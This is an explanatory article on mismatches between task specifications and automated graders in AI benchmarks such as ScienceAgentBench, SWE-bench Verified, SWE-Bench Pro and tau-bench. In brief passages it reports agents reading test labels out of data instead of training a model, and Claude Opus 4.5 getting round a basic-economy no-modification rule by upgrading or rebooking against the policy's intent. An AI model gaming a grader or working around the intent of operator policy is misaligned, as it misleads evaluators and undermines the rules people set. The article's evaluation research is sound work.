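# Judge bias and spec-evaluation mismatch in automated grading of AI outputs

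## What an automated grader does and how it can be wrong

Researchers and companies measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an output succeeds. A benchmark may have hundreds of tasks, and dozens of systems may attempt them, so grading is usually automated. Some automated graders are scripts that run tests on the output or compare it with a stored answer. Others, called judges, are language models that read the output and return a verdict or a score. Both kinds should apply the task's specification, which consists of the instructions the system received and any conventions it could reasonably infer from the materials supplied. When the grader checks something else, the benchmark has a spec-evaluation mismatch, and correct outputs can fail or wrong ones pass.

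Task 12 of *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a simple case of a grader checking for something other than what the task specified. The benchmark consists of 102 data-analysis tasks adapted from code in 44 peer-reviewed papers, each requiring an AI system to write a Python program. In Task 12, the program must build a model that predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins, use it to rank antiviral drugs against a COVID-19 target, and save the ranked list "with one SMILES per line". SMILES is a text notation for chemical structure; the antiviral foscarnet, for example, can be written `OC(=O)P(=O)(O)O`. However, the grading script searches the saved lines for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it would fail a program that followed the instructions and could pass one that wrote names instead.

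Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the contradiction with BenchGuard, a tool that has language models cross-check a benchmark's files, and reported it in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* The benchmark's developers confirmed it. Either making the script read SMILES or changing the instruction to ask for names would fix the task. In *D3-Gym*, Moussa, Li and colleagues (2026), who include members of the benchmark's original team, changed the instruction.

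### From submission to verdict

Tu and colleagues divide an automatically graded task into four parts. The instruction tells the system what to produce. The reference solution is the benchmark author's program or answer. The grader turns an output into a verdict. The environment is the computer setup in which everything runs, including installed packages, file paths and limits on time and memory. In ScienceAgentBench, the system also receives a listing and preview of the data, and sometimes notes from an expert, which are also part of the specification.

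Suppose a system submits a program for task 12. One software tool lists the packages the program uses, and a second, helped by hand-written rules, adds them to an environment that starts with seven standard packages. The benchmark then runs the program. If the program crashes or saves its result under the wrong file name, it fails, however good the analysis is. If the right file appears, the task's own script opens it and passes the program only if the five top-ranked drugs match the reference top five.

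Other tasks use the same process with different criteria. A model that predicts drug toxicity passes if it reaches 0.77 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect. For figures, Chen and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. It compares the submitted figure with the reference figure three times, and the average score determines whether the submission passes. A map of fire-station coverage in Toronto needs an average of at least 60.

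A correct program can still score zero if the environment lacks a package, the reference ranking is wrong, or the script checks for the wrong thing. The score alone therefore cannot show whether the fault lies in the system, the environment, the reference solution or the grader.

For agents, which take many actions in a row, the grader's designer also has to choose what the grader inspects. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run (its trace) from the final state of the environment. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the closing message can therefore reach the opposite verdict from one that queries the database.

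### Two sets of outputs

A sound grader passes all the outputs that satisfy the specification and no others. A grader can be wrong by failing an output that satisfies the specification (a false rejection) or by passing one that doesn't (a false acceptance). In task 12, almost no output both satisfies the specification and passes, because the specification requires a ranked list of SMILES strings and the grader passes ranked lists of names.

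*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls the same requirement outcome validity, meaning that a task succeeds if and only if the evaluation result is positive. This rules out both false rejections and false acceptances. The paper distinguishes outcome validity from task validity, which requires that success at the task show the capability the benchmark claims to measure, and which a task can lack even when its grader is flawless.

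Both errors occur in practice. Anthropic describes a false rejection that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in its own benchmark. Several tasks asked agents to optimise to a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so an agent that stopped at the target, as instructed, did worse than one that ignored it. In early trials, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents read the correct labels out of the test data and reported those instead of training the model the task asked for. A script that checks only the predictions would falsely accept such a submission and give it full marks, so the team replaced the labels with dummy values such as −1 in the copy agents can see.

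Anthropic recommends that every task have a reference solution that passes all of the task's graders. This check is useful because it proves that a pass is possible, but it covers only one acceptable output. The graders may still fail other valid outputs and pass any number of invalid ones.

The boundary of S is not always clear. Chen and colleagues deliberately keep their instructions short, because working scientists do not spell everything out, so some requirements must be inferred. BenchGuard's prompts allow an instruction to omit details that a system can discover by opening the data, such as file and column names, but not a choice of method or threshold that it has no way to discover. Anthropic's test is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. When they would not, calling a rejection "false" is partly a judgement about what the instruction meant.

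### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Nobody can list every member of S for a realistic task, so people estimate a grader's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of a more trusted grader on a sample of outputs. The obvious statistic is the percentage of verdicts that match, but it can be very misleading when most outputs fail.

D3-Gym supplies a good example. It is a collection of 565 scientific tasks whose grading scripts a language model wrote. To test the method, Moussa and colleagues took 50 further tasks for which PhD students had spent 175 hours writing and validating scripts by hand, and ran both kinds of script on the same 424 candidate programs. Their published percentages imply these counts:

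| | Human-written script passes | Human-written script fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated script passes | 39 | 33 | 72 |
| Generated script fails | 20 | 332 | 352 |
| Total | 59 | 365 | 424 |

The scripts agreed on 371 of 424 programs, or 87.5%. Moussa and colleagues also tried a cruder method, in which the model wrote each script in one step from the instruction and the reference code. Those scripts marked every program as failing, including all 59 that the human-written scripts passed, yet they agreed with the human-written scripts 86.1% of the time.

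Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own pass rate but gave its verdicts independently of the other:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the table, the human-written scripts pass 13.9% of programs and the generated scripts pass 17.0%. By chance, both would pass a program 2.4% of the time (0.139 × 0.170) and both would fail it 71.5% of the time (0.861 × 0.830), so chance agreement, p_e, is about 0.738. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.738) / (1 − 0.738), or about 0.52. For the scripts that fail everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.861, so kappa is exactly 0. Kappa can also be negative. When Moussa and colleagues withheld the reference outputs from the model that wrote the scripts, the scripts passed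 four programs, all of which the human-written scripts failed, and kappa comes to about −0.02 despite 85.1% agreement.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends heavily on the balance of passes and fails. In a separate check, Moussa and colleagues compared a judge with one human annotator on 52 task outputs. The two agreed on 48, or 92.3%, which was less than five points higher than the agreement on the generated scripts, yet kappa was 0.85. The annotator had accepted 31 outputs and rejected 21, so chance alone would have produced only about 50% agreement.

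Kappa is also limited because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike, and here they differ. If we take the human-written scripts as correct, the generated scripts wrongly reject 20 of the 59 good programs, about a third. They wrongly accept only 9% of the bad programs, but bad programs are so common that these make up 33 of the 72 passes. Moussa and colleagues say that solutions accepted by the generated scripts reliably correspond to ones the human-written scripts would accept. That is hard to believe when the human-written scripts reject 46% of the solutions the generated scripts accept. The two overall pass rates differ by only three points because the wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out.

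The trusted grader can also be wrong. One of the 50 tasks asks for a model that predicts how readily polymers crystallise, and the human-written script passes any model with a mean squared error of up to 350. Moussa and colleagues point out that a model predicting close to the average for every polymer could have an error of about 300 and pass. The generated script would fail that model because it also tests how much of the variation the model explains. A comparison like the one above would count this as a false rejection by the generated script, but it is probably a false acceptance by the human-written one.

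### Five kinds of fault, and two meanings of "judge bias"

BenchGuard sorts faults in the grader into five kinds:

- Judge bias: the grader penalises a valid alternative that does the same job as the reference solution.
- Mismatch: the grader checks something different from what the specification asks.
- Incomplete coverage: the grader cannot handle every valid output format.
- Wrong tolerance: a numeric threshold is too strict or too lenient.
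- Unhandled non-determinism: the grader expects identical output from a computation that varies between runs.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. "Coverage" here refers to output formats, so a script that checks only half the instruction would have to count as mismatch. Task 12 fits mismatch well enough, but it would also fit Tu and colleagues' separate category for instructions that conflict with the grader. Judge bias and incomplete coverage, as defined, only cause graders to reject valid work, whereas a wrong tolerance can also cause them to accept invalid work.

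"Judge bias" has two meanings. In BenchGuard, it means anchoring, where a judge rejects valid alternatives because they differ from one reference solution. In most of the literature on language-model judges, it means preference bias, where the verdict shifts with features irrelevant to the task, such as the order in which two answers appear, their length, or which model wrote them. Anchoring requires a reference answer, or a rubric derived from one, and produces false rejections, while preference bias can occur without a reference and move a verdict in either direction. A judge can have either problem without the other, so finding that it is "unbiased" in one sense doesn't show that it is unbiased in the other.

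Anchoring can affect human graders too. Chen and colleagues had people score programs against rubrics derived from reference programs. In some tasks, the reference program trains a neural network while the submitted program uses a random forest, a different kind of model that can perform satisfactorily on the same test data. They warn that a rater following the rubric may overlook this equivalence.

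### Why authors miss these faults

The contradiction in task 12 survived several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues explain such cases with two older ideas. Design fixation, which Jansson and Smith described in 1991, is designers' tendency to keep features of a solution they already know. The curse of knowledge, from a 1989 paper by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, is the difficulty informed people have in setting aside what they know when they predict what others will think. Someone writing a reference solution makes many small choices that come to seem obvious to them, so the instruction doesn't mention these choices even though the grader depends on them.

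One question in BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, probably doesn't match its reference program. The question asks about "all significantly differentially expressed genes", but the program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis. Experts who re-reviewed the question left this unchanged. Tu and colleagues suspect that the program's author had a sound methodological reason for removing the samples, but a system reading the question wouldn't know that reason. They class the case as a strong possible inconsistency, not a confirmed defect.

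Annotators for ScienceAgentBench wrote the reference program first, then the grading script, and the instruction last, an order that would encourage fixation. The review procedure suggests another, simpler explanation, which is that the nine subject experts may not have reviewed the grading script. Chen and colleagues list the instruction, the dataset information, the reference program and the scoring rubrics as what they showed the experts, but not the script. Annotators later reran one another's reference programs to confirm the results. This would not expose a fault like the one in task 12, because the reference program writes drug names and the script looks for them.

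Tu and colleagues offered fixation as an interpretation but did not test it against this alternative, and both could easily contribute. The procedural gap is easier to close. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, and a reviewer can apply it only by reading the script and the instruction side by side.

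## Tests that demand what the task did not ask, or check less than it asked

The annotators of ScienceAgentBench wrote grading scripts for their own tasks, but builders of coding benchmarks often borrow tests from a software project's history, where a developer wrote them for a different purpose. SWE-bench (2023) borrows its tests this way. It uses resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each issue is paired with the pull request that resolved it, which is the code change the project's maintainers accepted. An AI system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch.

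The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the system never sees, and a patch must pass all of them. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else.

Most of the trouble comes from the first set of tests. A developer writes them to confirm that one particular change works, so they can depend on the developer's choices that the issue never mentions. Contributors and maintainers may have settled some of those choices in a long discussion, but the AI system sees only the original issue.

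OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case, the task pylint-4551. A user complained that pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, ignores type hints. If a class declares `a: str = None`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer's fix included a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, though nothing in the issue suggests that name. A patch that draws the right diagram but has no function called `get_annotation` fails because Python cannot load the test file.

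### Four kinds of mismatch in coding tests

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, sorts the faults in coding tasks into four kinds:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The test enforces an implementation detail that the prompt leaves open | False rejection |
| Missing requirement | The test checks behaviour that the prompt omits and a reader could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
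| Low coverage | The test checks only part of the behaviour that the prompt requests | False acceptance |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards behaviour that the test rejects | False rejection of outputs that follow the prompt |

The pylint task's test is too strict, since a patch can do everything the user wanted and still fail. In sympy-18199, by contrast, the prompt leaves out whole pieces of work that the tests check. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder on division by p. The prompt describes a bug in which the function fails to return the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, 17² and 0⁵ both leave no remainder on division by 17, so `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0. But the pull request that fixed this bug also fixed two other issues with the same function, and the benchmark took its tests from the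 whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in the prompt and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

The two faults overlap. One could treat the name `get_annotation` as a requirement missing from the pylint prompt and fix the task by adding it. Testing the diagram would be a better fix, because that is what the user cared about. In sympy-18199 the tests themselves may be fine, and the benchmark's builders could either drop the extra tests or describe all three issues.

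### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried once to remove such faults. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

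OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of these, requirements were missing from the prompt in 26, and the other 7 had assorted problems.

The 59.4% figure is the share of audited tasks that were faulty, not the share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because a model often failed them, and tests that reject correct work cause such failures, so the sample was bound to contain a high concentration of bad tests. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so they probably contain few tests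 that reject correct patches. They could still contain any number that accept wrong ones, because a test that is too easy to pass makes a task look solved. Even the minimum is well above an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

Tests with unstated requirements also reward a model for having seen the answer. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. A model with no memory of Django's release notes could write equally good code and still fail the tests.

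### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its tasks also come from the histories of software projects, with hidden tests for each new feature. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too.

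An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often clarifies a vague prompt. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, judging it from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis.

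The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers' categories overlapped with those of the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. The engineers more often gave a task several labels and more often said that a test checked too little. They chose that as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

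One of the broken tasks asks for code that turns table-of-contents entries into Markdown, a plain-text format for formatted documents. The prompt specifies the spacing precisely and gives examples. For a top-level chapter, the output should begin with one space, then a vertical bar, then the title "Chapter 1", but the hidden test requires two spaces before the bar. The test also requires two spaces for an entry that begins with two asterisks, where the prompt again shows one. A system can pass only by departing from the prompt's format, so neither better programming nor more careful reading would help.

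The two reviews largely agree, which supports the 30% figure, but both looked only at flagged tasks. The other 445 received no deep review, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed. The filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which suits it to finding tests that reject good work, but it may be worse at finding tests that accept bad work.

The engineers' count of 249 broken tasks could also be too high. They knew they were looking for faults, and a filter had already picked out the tasks they reviewed. "Not broken" was not the most common label for any of the 286 tasks. OpenAI does not report giving the engineers any unflagged tasks for comparison, which would have shown how often they call an ordinary task broken. It also does not explain why the count excludes the other 37 tasks, since "not broken" was not the most common label for those either.

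A model can pass a broken task. One that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails only about 144, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agent-assisted review judged broken. Low coverage can explain about 30 of those passes. In the others, the model passed despite a strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading prompt, either by guessing the developer's choice, inferring it from nearby code or remembering the real project.

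According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed. This is similar to OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI counted tasks on which the grader could err, while Datacurve measured how often it did err across trials, which are single attempts at a task. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark and had a reason to look for faults.

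### Patches that pass the tests and still fall short

Low coverage is harder to notice than an overly strict test, because a wrong patch that passes looks like a success. Researchers can expose some of these patches by adding tests. METR instead had people review the code.

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares test-based grading with human review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue, and about 38% (±19 points) of its attempts passed the original developer's tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

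Only four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other code quality problems, and one lacked part of the core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable.

The patch with missing functionality is a false acceptance. Whether the others are too depends on what the specification included. METR had told the agent to implement the issue fully, and both projects have high standards for documentation and testing that an agent could learn from the existing code. If that instruction and those standards are part of the specification, the patches did not satisfy it and the tests should not have passed them. If the issue is read as a request for working code, the tests gave the right verdict and METR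 was measuring something else. The study covered four patches and used METR's own staff as reviewers, so it cannot establish a false-acceptance rate under either reading.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a much larger follow-up. ("PR" means pull request, and "main" is the official version of a project's code.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches from five AI models. They reviewed on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI systems.

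Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR treats that figure as the practical maximum and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (34.9 without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

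The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It remained even when patches counted as successes if the maintainer thought they were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR found some sign that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but this result changed with the choice of models, and METR calls it weak.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the issue or because they broke other code, and the tests were wrong to accept those. They rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the 24 points are not the rate at which SWE-bench's tests accept incorrect patches. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a patch after review. The newest model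 in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

The follow-up also has some evidence on false rejections, which appears to conflict with OpenAI's. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI had found faulty tests in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 often failed. Part of the difference is probably chance. METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five. METR also used a stricter standard, counting a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, and maintainers turned down many patches that worked. OpenAI asked only whether the tests could reject code that works. METR's figure therefore does not show that the tests in SWE-bench Verified seldom reject working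 code.

### Policies with more than one reading

The same problem arises outside programming, wherever a benchmark's author has to interpret written rules. In τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, AI agents do customer-service work using a written policy and tools for changing bookings or orders. A language model plays the customer. The grader compares the agent's actions with one "gold" set chosen by an annotator. This works only if the policy determines what the agent should do.

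Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a benchmark task in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later. The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," but it also allows cabin changes on all reservations, including basic economy, and flight changes in other cabins. Anthropic's model proposed upgrading the customer to a higher cabin and then changing the flights, and the policy allows both steps in that order. The expected answer was a refusal, so the benchmark scored the attempt as a failure.

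Anthropic's announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, the technical document published with the model, is less flattering. It says the model followed the letter of the policy but went against its apparent intent, and it reports a second route around the rule, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. Both accounts are reasonable, which is a problem for a grader that accepts only one answer. The model stopped using these routes when Anthropic added wording to clarify that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification. The original verdict therefore depended on wording missing from the policy, and is weak evidence of whether the model will obey a clear rule.

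Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and ran its models again. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 from 63% to 77.9%. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had nearly tied, were now about ten points apart. These gains don't show how much the loopholes alone had lowered scores, because Anthropic fixed several other faults in set-up and grading at the same time. It was also revising a test of its own models, although it sent the corrections to the benchmark's makers. Anthropic advised against using the airline section to compare models.

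In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) calls a point in a policy a loophole if the text would let a competent agent justify more than one action. If the gold action is wrong under every reading, he calls it an annotation conflict, and the annotator has to correct the answer. Such errors seem to have been common in the original τ-bench. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a cleaned version hosted at Princeton, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, and the reasons given for removing the others include gold answers that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling.

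Cao read the airline and retail policies clause by clause and found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. In 1,968 runs by three models, he found that loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. The retail tools usually prevent disputes. Once an agent has modified an order, for instance, the software rejects further changes, whether or not the policy allows them. According to the airline policy, the software does not check eligibility for many decisions, so the agent has to interpret the rule.

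Tasks 2 and 27 depend on a clause about compensation for delays, under which an agent may offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The agents took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing, which seems the more natural reading. The annotator read it differently, and only one of 24 attempts matched the gold answer.

The models succeeded 37% of the time on the seven affected tasks, compared with 51% on the rest. GPT-5 had the largest gap, 32.1% against 64.5%, while the other two models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each lost about five points. Cao argues that the affected tasks cannot simply be harder, because the strongest model should then have had the smallest gap.

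The argument is suggestive, but Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks where at least one attempt had failed, so tasks that every agent solved every time could appear only in the comparison group. That alone would lower the affected group's average. The affected group also has only seven tasks, and GPT-5's result rests on 28 attempts at them. The ambiguities are a stronger finding than the 14-point gap because anyone can check them against the text.

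Sierra has since released τ³-bench, which includes many corrections suggested by users. According to Cao, Sierra revised all seven affected tasks by changing the customer's instructions or the gold actions, but left the policy unchanged. The corrected tasks are inconsistent, since task 32 allows an agent to upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flights, while task 45 requires the agent to refuse. Adding one sentence to the policy could have settled both tasks and any later task that depends on the same clause.

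### Whether prompts should leave things out

Gabor argues in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?* that fixing these mismatches by writing down every requirement makes a benchmark less useful. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, the program developers use to track changes to code. The result passed a set of simple tests, but he later found that it let users commit and modify files outside the repository, the folder git is supposed to manage. This is a serious defect, but the instructions had not mentioned it.

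Gabor says that if he were auditing the task, he would call a hidden test for this defect overly strict. The usual fix would be to add the rule to the instructions. But if the instructions list every side effect and edge case, the task measures only whether a system can follow a detailed list, while an employer wants a developer who thinks of such things unprompted. He suggests this is one reason coding scores have risen faster than the usefulness of coding agents. He also ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, a few times against updated tests, and 75% of its programs had the same defect.

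He is right about what employers want, and METR's reviews support him. Many of the maintainers' objections were to the absence of things that an experienced contributor does without being told. But his argument does not justify most of the unstated requirements that the audits found. Professional judgement would not lead a developer to name a function `get_annotation`, or to put two spaces where the instructions show one, so a system that passes those tests has either been lucky or seen the answer.

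Gabor's example is less certain than he suggests. A reader replied that a reasonable developer might leave this protection out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for, and guessed that models would do better if the prompt said the code was for a valuable commercial product. One compromise is to state the task's purpose but leave the requirement unstated. "Write a version of git that a company will run on code from strangers" does not mention files outside the repository, but a competent developer should think of them.

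Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict is a good start for judging whether an unstated requirement is fair, but an expert who has read the reference solution may find its choices obvious. A stricter check would be to give the prompt and its accompanying materials to several competent people who have seen neither the tests nor the reference solution, and ask them to do the task. The requirement is fair if nearly all of them meet it without a reminder and the test accepts every way they meet it. If they disagree, the test's author should put the requirement in the prompt or remove it from the test.

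The function name in the pylint task and the two extra fixes in sympy-18199 clearly fail this standard. The airline upgrade would probably fail too, because Anthropic described the same behaviour as legitimate in one document and contrary to the policy's intent in another. Documentation in stdlib-js would probably pass if the prompt asked for a patch ready to merge. A missing file path is a common borderline case. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests check only one location. If every similar script in the materials is in the same folder, people will put the new one there too, and the test is fair. If the folder is empty, they will choose different locations, and the test is unfair.

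Recruiting several people for each task is expensive. A cheaper check is to have a reviewer point to the line in the prompt, pattern in the existing code or accepted professional standard from which a system could have inferred the requirement. A benchmark that deliberately includes unstated requirements should score them separately from the stated ones. In Gabor's example, a single failing grade would hide both that the program did everything it was asked to do and that it was unsafe.

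## Matching answers by text, format or final state

Coding benchmarks run a program against hidden tests to check what it does. When a task ends in a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a list of names, a script usually compares it with a stored reference answer. The same answer can take many forms, and the script has to accept all of them while rejecting wrong answers that look similar.

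### Extracting, normalising and comparing

A matching script extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences of form that should not matter, and compares the result with the reference. Each step can produce a wrong verdict.

Extraction usually relies on a marker. In maths benchmarks, the script often reads only what the model puts inside `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. A model that finds the right answer but writes it in an ordinary sentence gets no credit. That verdict is defensible if the prompt asked for the box, because the format was then part of the specification, but otherwise it is a false rejection. Looser extraction can accept wrong answers. A script that takes the last number in a response would read "the answer is 12, not 15" as 15, and would pass it if the reference were 15.

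Normalisation can remove too much. Tu and colleagues found that in BixBench question bix-37-q4, normalisation removes a minus sign. If the grader removes it from both the submitted and reference answers, it will accept an answer with the wrong sign, such as 2.5 for −2.5. If it removes the sign only from the submitted answer, it will reject a correct −2.5. As with the samples dropped in another BixBench question, they consider this a strong possibility but not a confirmed defect.

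Exact text comparison can be too strict. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, give the example of a test that compares a program's output with a stored text ending in a newline, the invisible character that ends a line. A program that prints the same content without the final newline fails. Stripping blank space from both texts would fix this test but make some others too lenient. The prompt for the table-of-contents task in SWE-Bench Pro specified the exact spacing, so a comparison that ignored spaces would pass programs that got the spacing wrong.

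*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examined widely used scripts for checking maths answers and found that their reliability differed by 41 percentage points, mostly because of how they handled blank space rather than how they parsed the mathematics. It also found a false acceptance that depended only on the size of the answer. One script rejected answers it had read, while another with a similar overall error rate failed to run on them.

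### When two expressions are the same answer

The numbers 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are equal, but no single rule for matching them works for every question. A grader that converts all three to a decimal gives the right verdict if the question asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, but it wrongly accepts 0.5 if the question asks for a fraction in lowest terms. If the question asks "what percentage", a bare 50 is correct and a bare 0.5 probably means half of one percent. A script that deletes percent signs turns 50% into 50, which no longer matches 0.5. If the script compensates by treating 50 and 0.5 as equal, it will accept 50 as a probability.

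The question's author can avoid the problem by stating the answer's format. One BixBench question asks for the difference between two groups of organisms in "treeness", a property of evolutionary trees. Experts who reviewed it added that the answer should be a decimal proportion, not a percentage. Tu and colleagues consider the addition arguably unnecessary because BixBench grades that question with a judge that accepts both forms, but it would have been essential with a matching script.

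Sometimes a grader needs to see the question to tell that two answers match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a problem that asks for an acute angle β. The reference answer is π/4, and a rule-based script rejected the model's answer of 45°. A script could convert degrees to radians, but it would need another rule for every other pair of units, such as hours and minutes.

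Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sorted false rejections of maths answers into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. Their examples include:

| Reference answer | Rejected response | When the two are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | When the question asks for the range of k |
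| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | Always |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | When the question lists the variables in that order |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | When the question implies degrees |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | When the question allows rounding |

Xu and colleagues count all five responses as correct. The last is debatable, because 85.71 only approximates 600/7, and a grader should not accept it when the question asks for an exact value.

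### How often rules and models are wrong

Researchers who train models call these graders verifiers. A rule-based verifier is a grading script with handwritten rules for equivalence. A model-based verifier is a judge that reads the response and the reference answer and decides whether they match.

Huang and colleagues measured how often three rule-based verifiers accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones on problems from four maths datasets. They used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched its reference, and its decisions agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (a kappa of 0.93). The verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones. The simplest, which mostly compares text, rejected 8% of correct answers on the MATH dataset and 22% on the harder Skywork-OR1. The other two, which can parse formulas, rejected about 5%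 on MATH and 12% to 14% on Skywork-OR1. On a general science dataset, the three verifiers rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

The study reports that rules reject 14% of correct maths answers on average, but that figure matches only the simplest of its three verifiers. The other two average 7% to 8%. Rules also rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, partly because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. A verifier that was adequate for last year's models may therefore underestimate the accuracy of newer ones.

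*TinyV* reports a rate that seems much higher because it is a share of rejected answers only. Xu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and checked them with a rule-based script called Prime Verifier. The script rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required box. Two language models rechecked these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. The abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, but it is under 9% of all the responses. People checked 200 of the 87,000 and found only one mistake, though they may have been as lenient about rounding as the models were.

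Language models recognise more valid forms of an answer than rules do, but they also accept more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues combined the two by sending an answer to a small model only if the rules had rejected it. With an off-the-shelf model, this reduced the share of correct answers that were rejected from about 7% to 4%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 0.5% to 2%.

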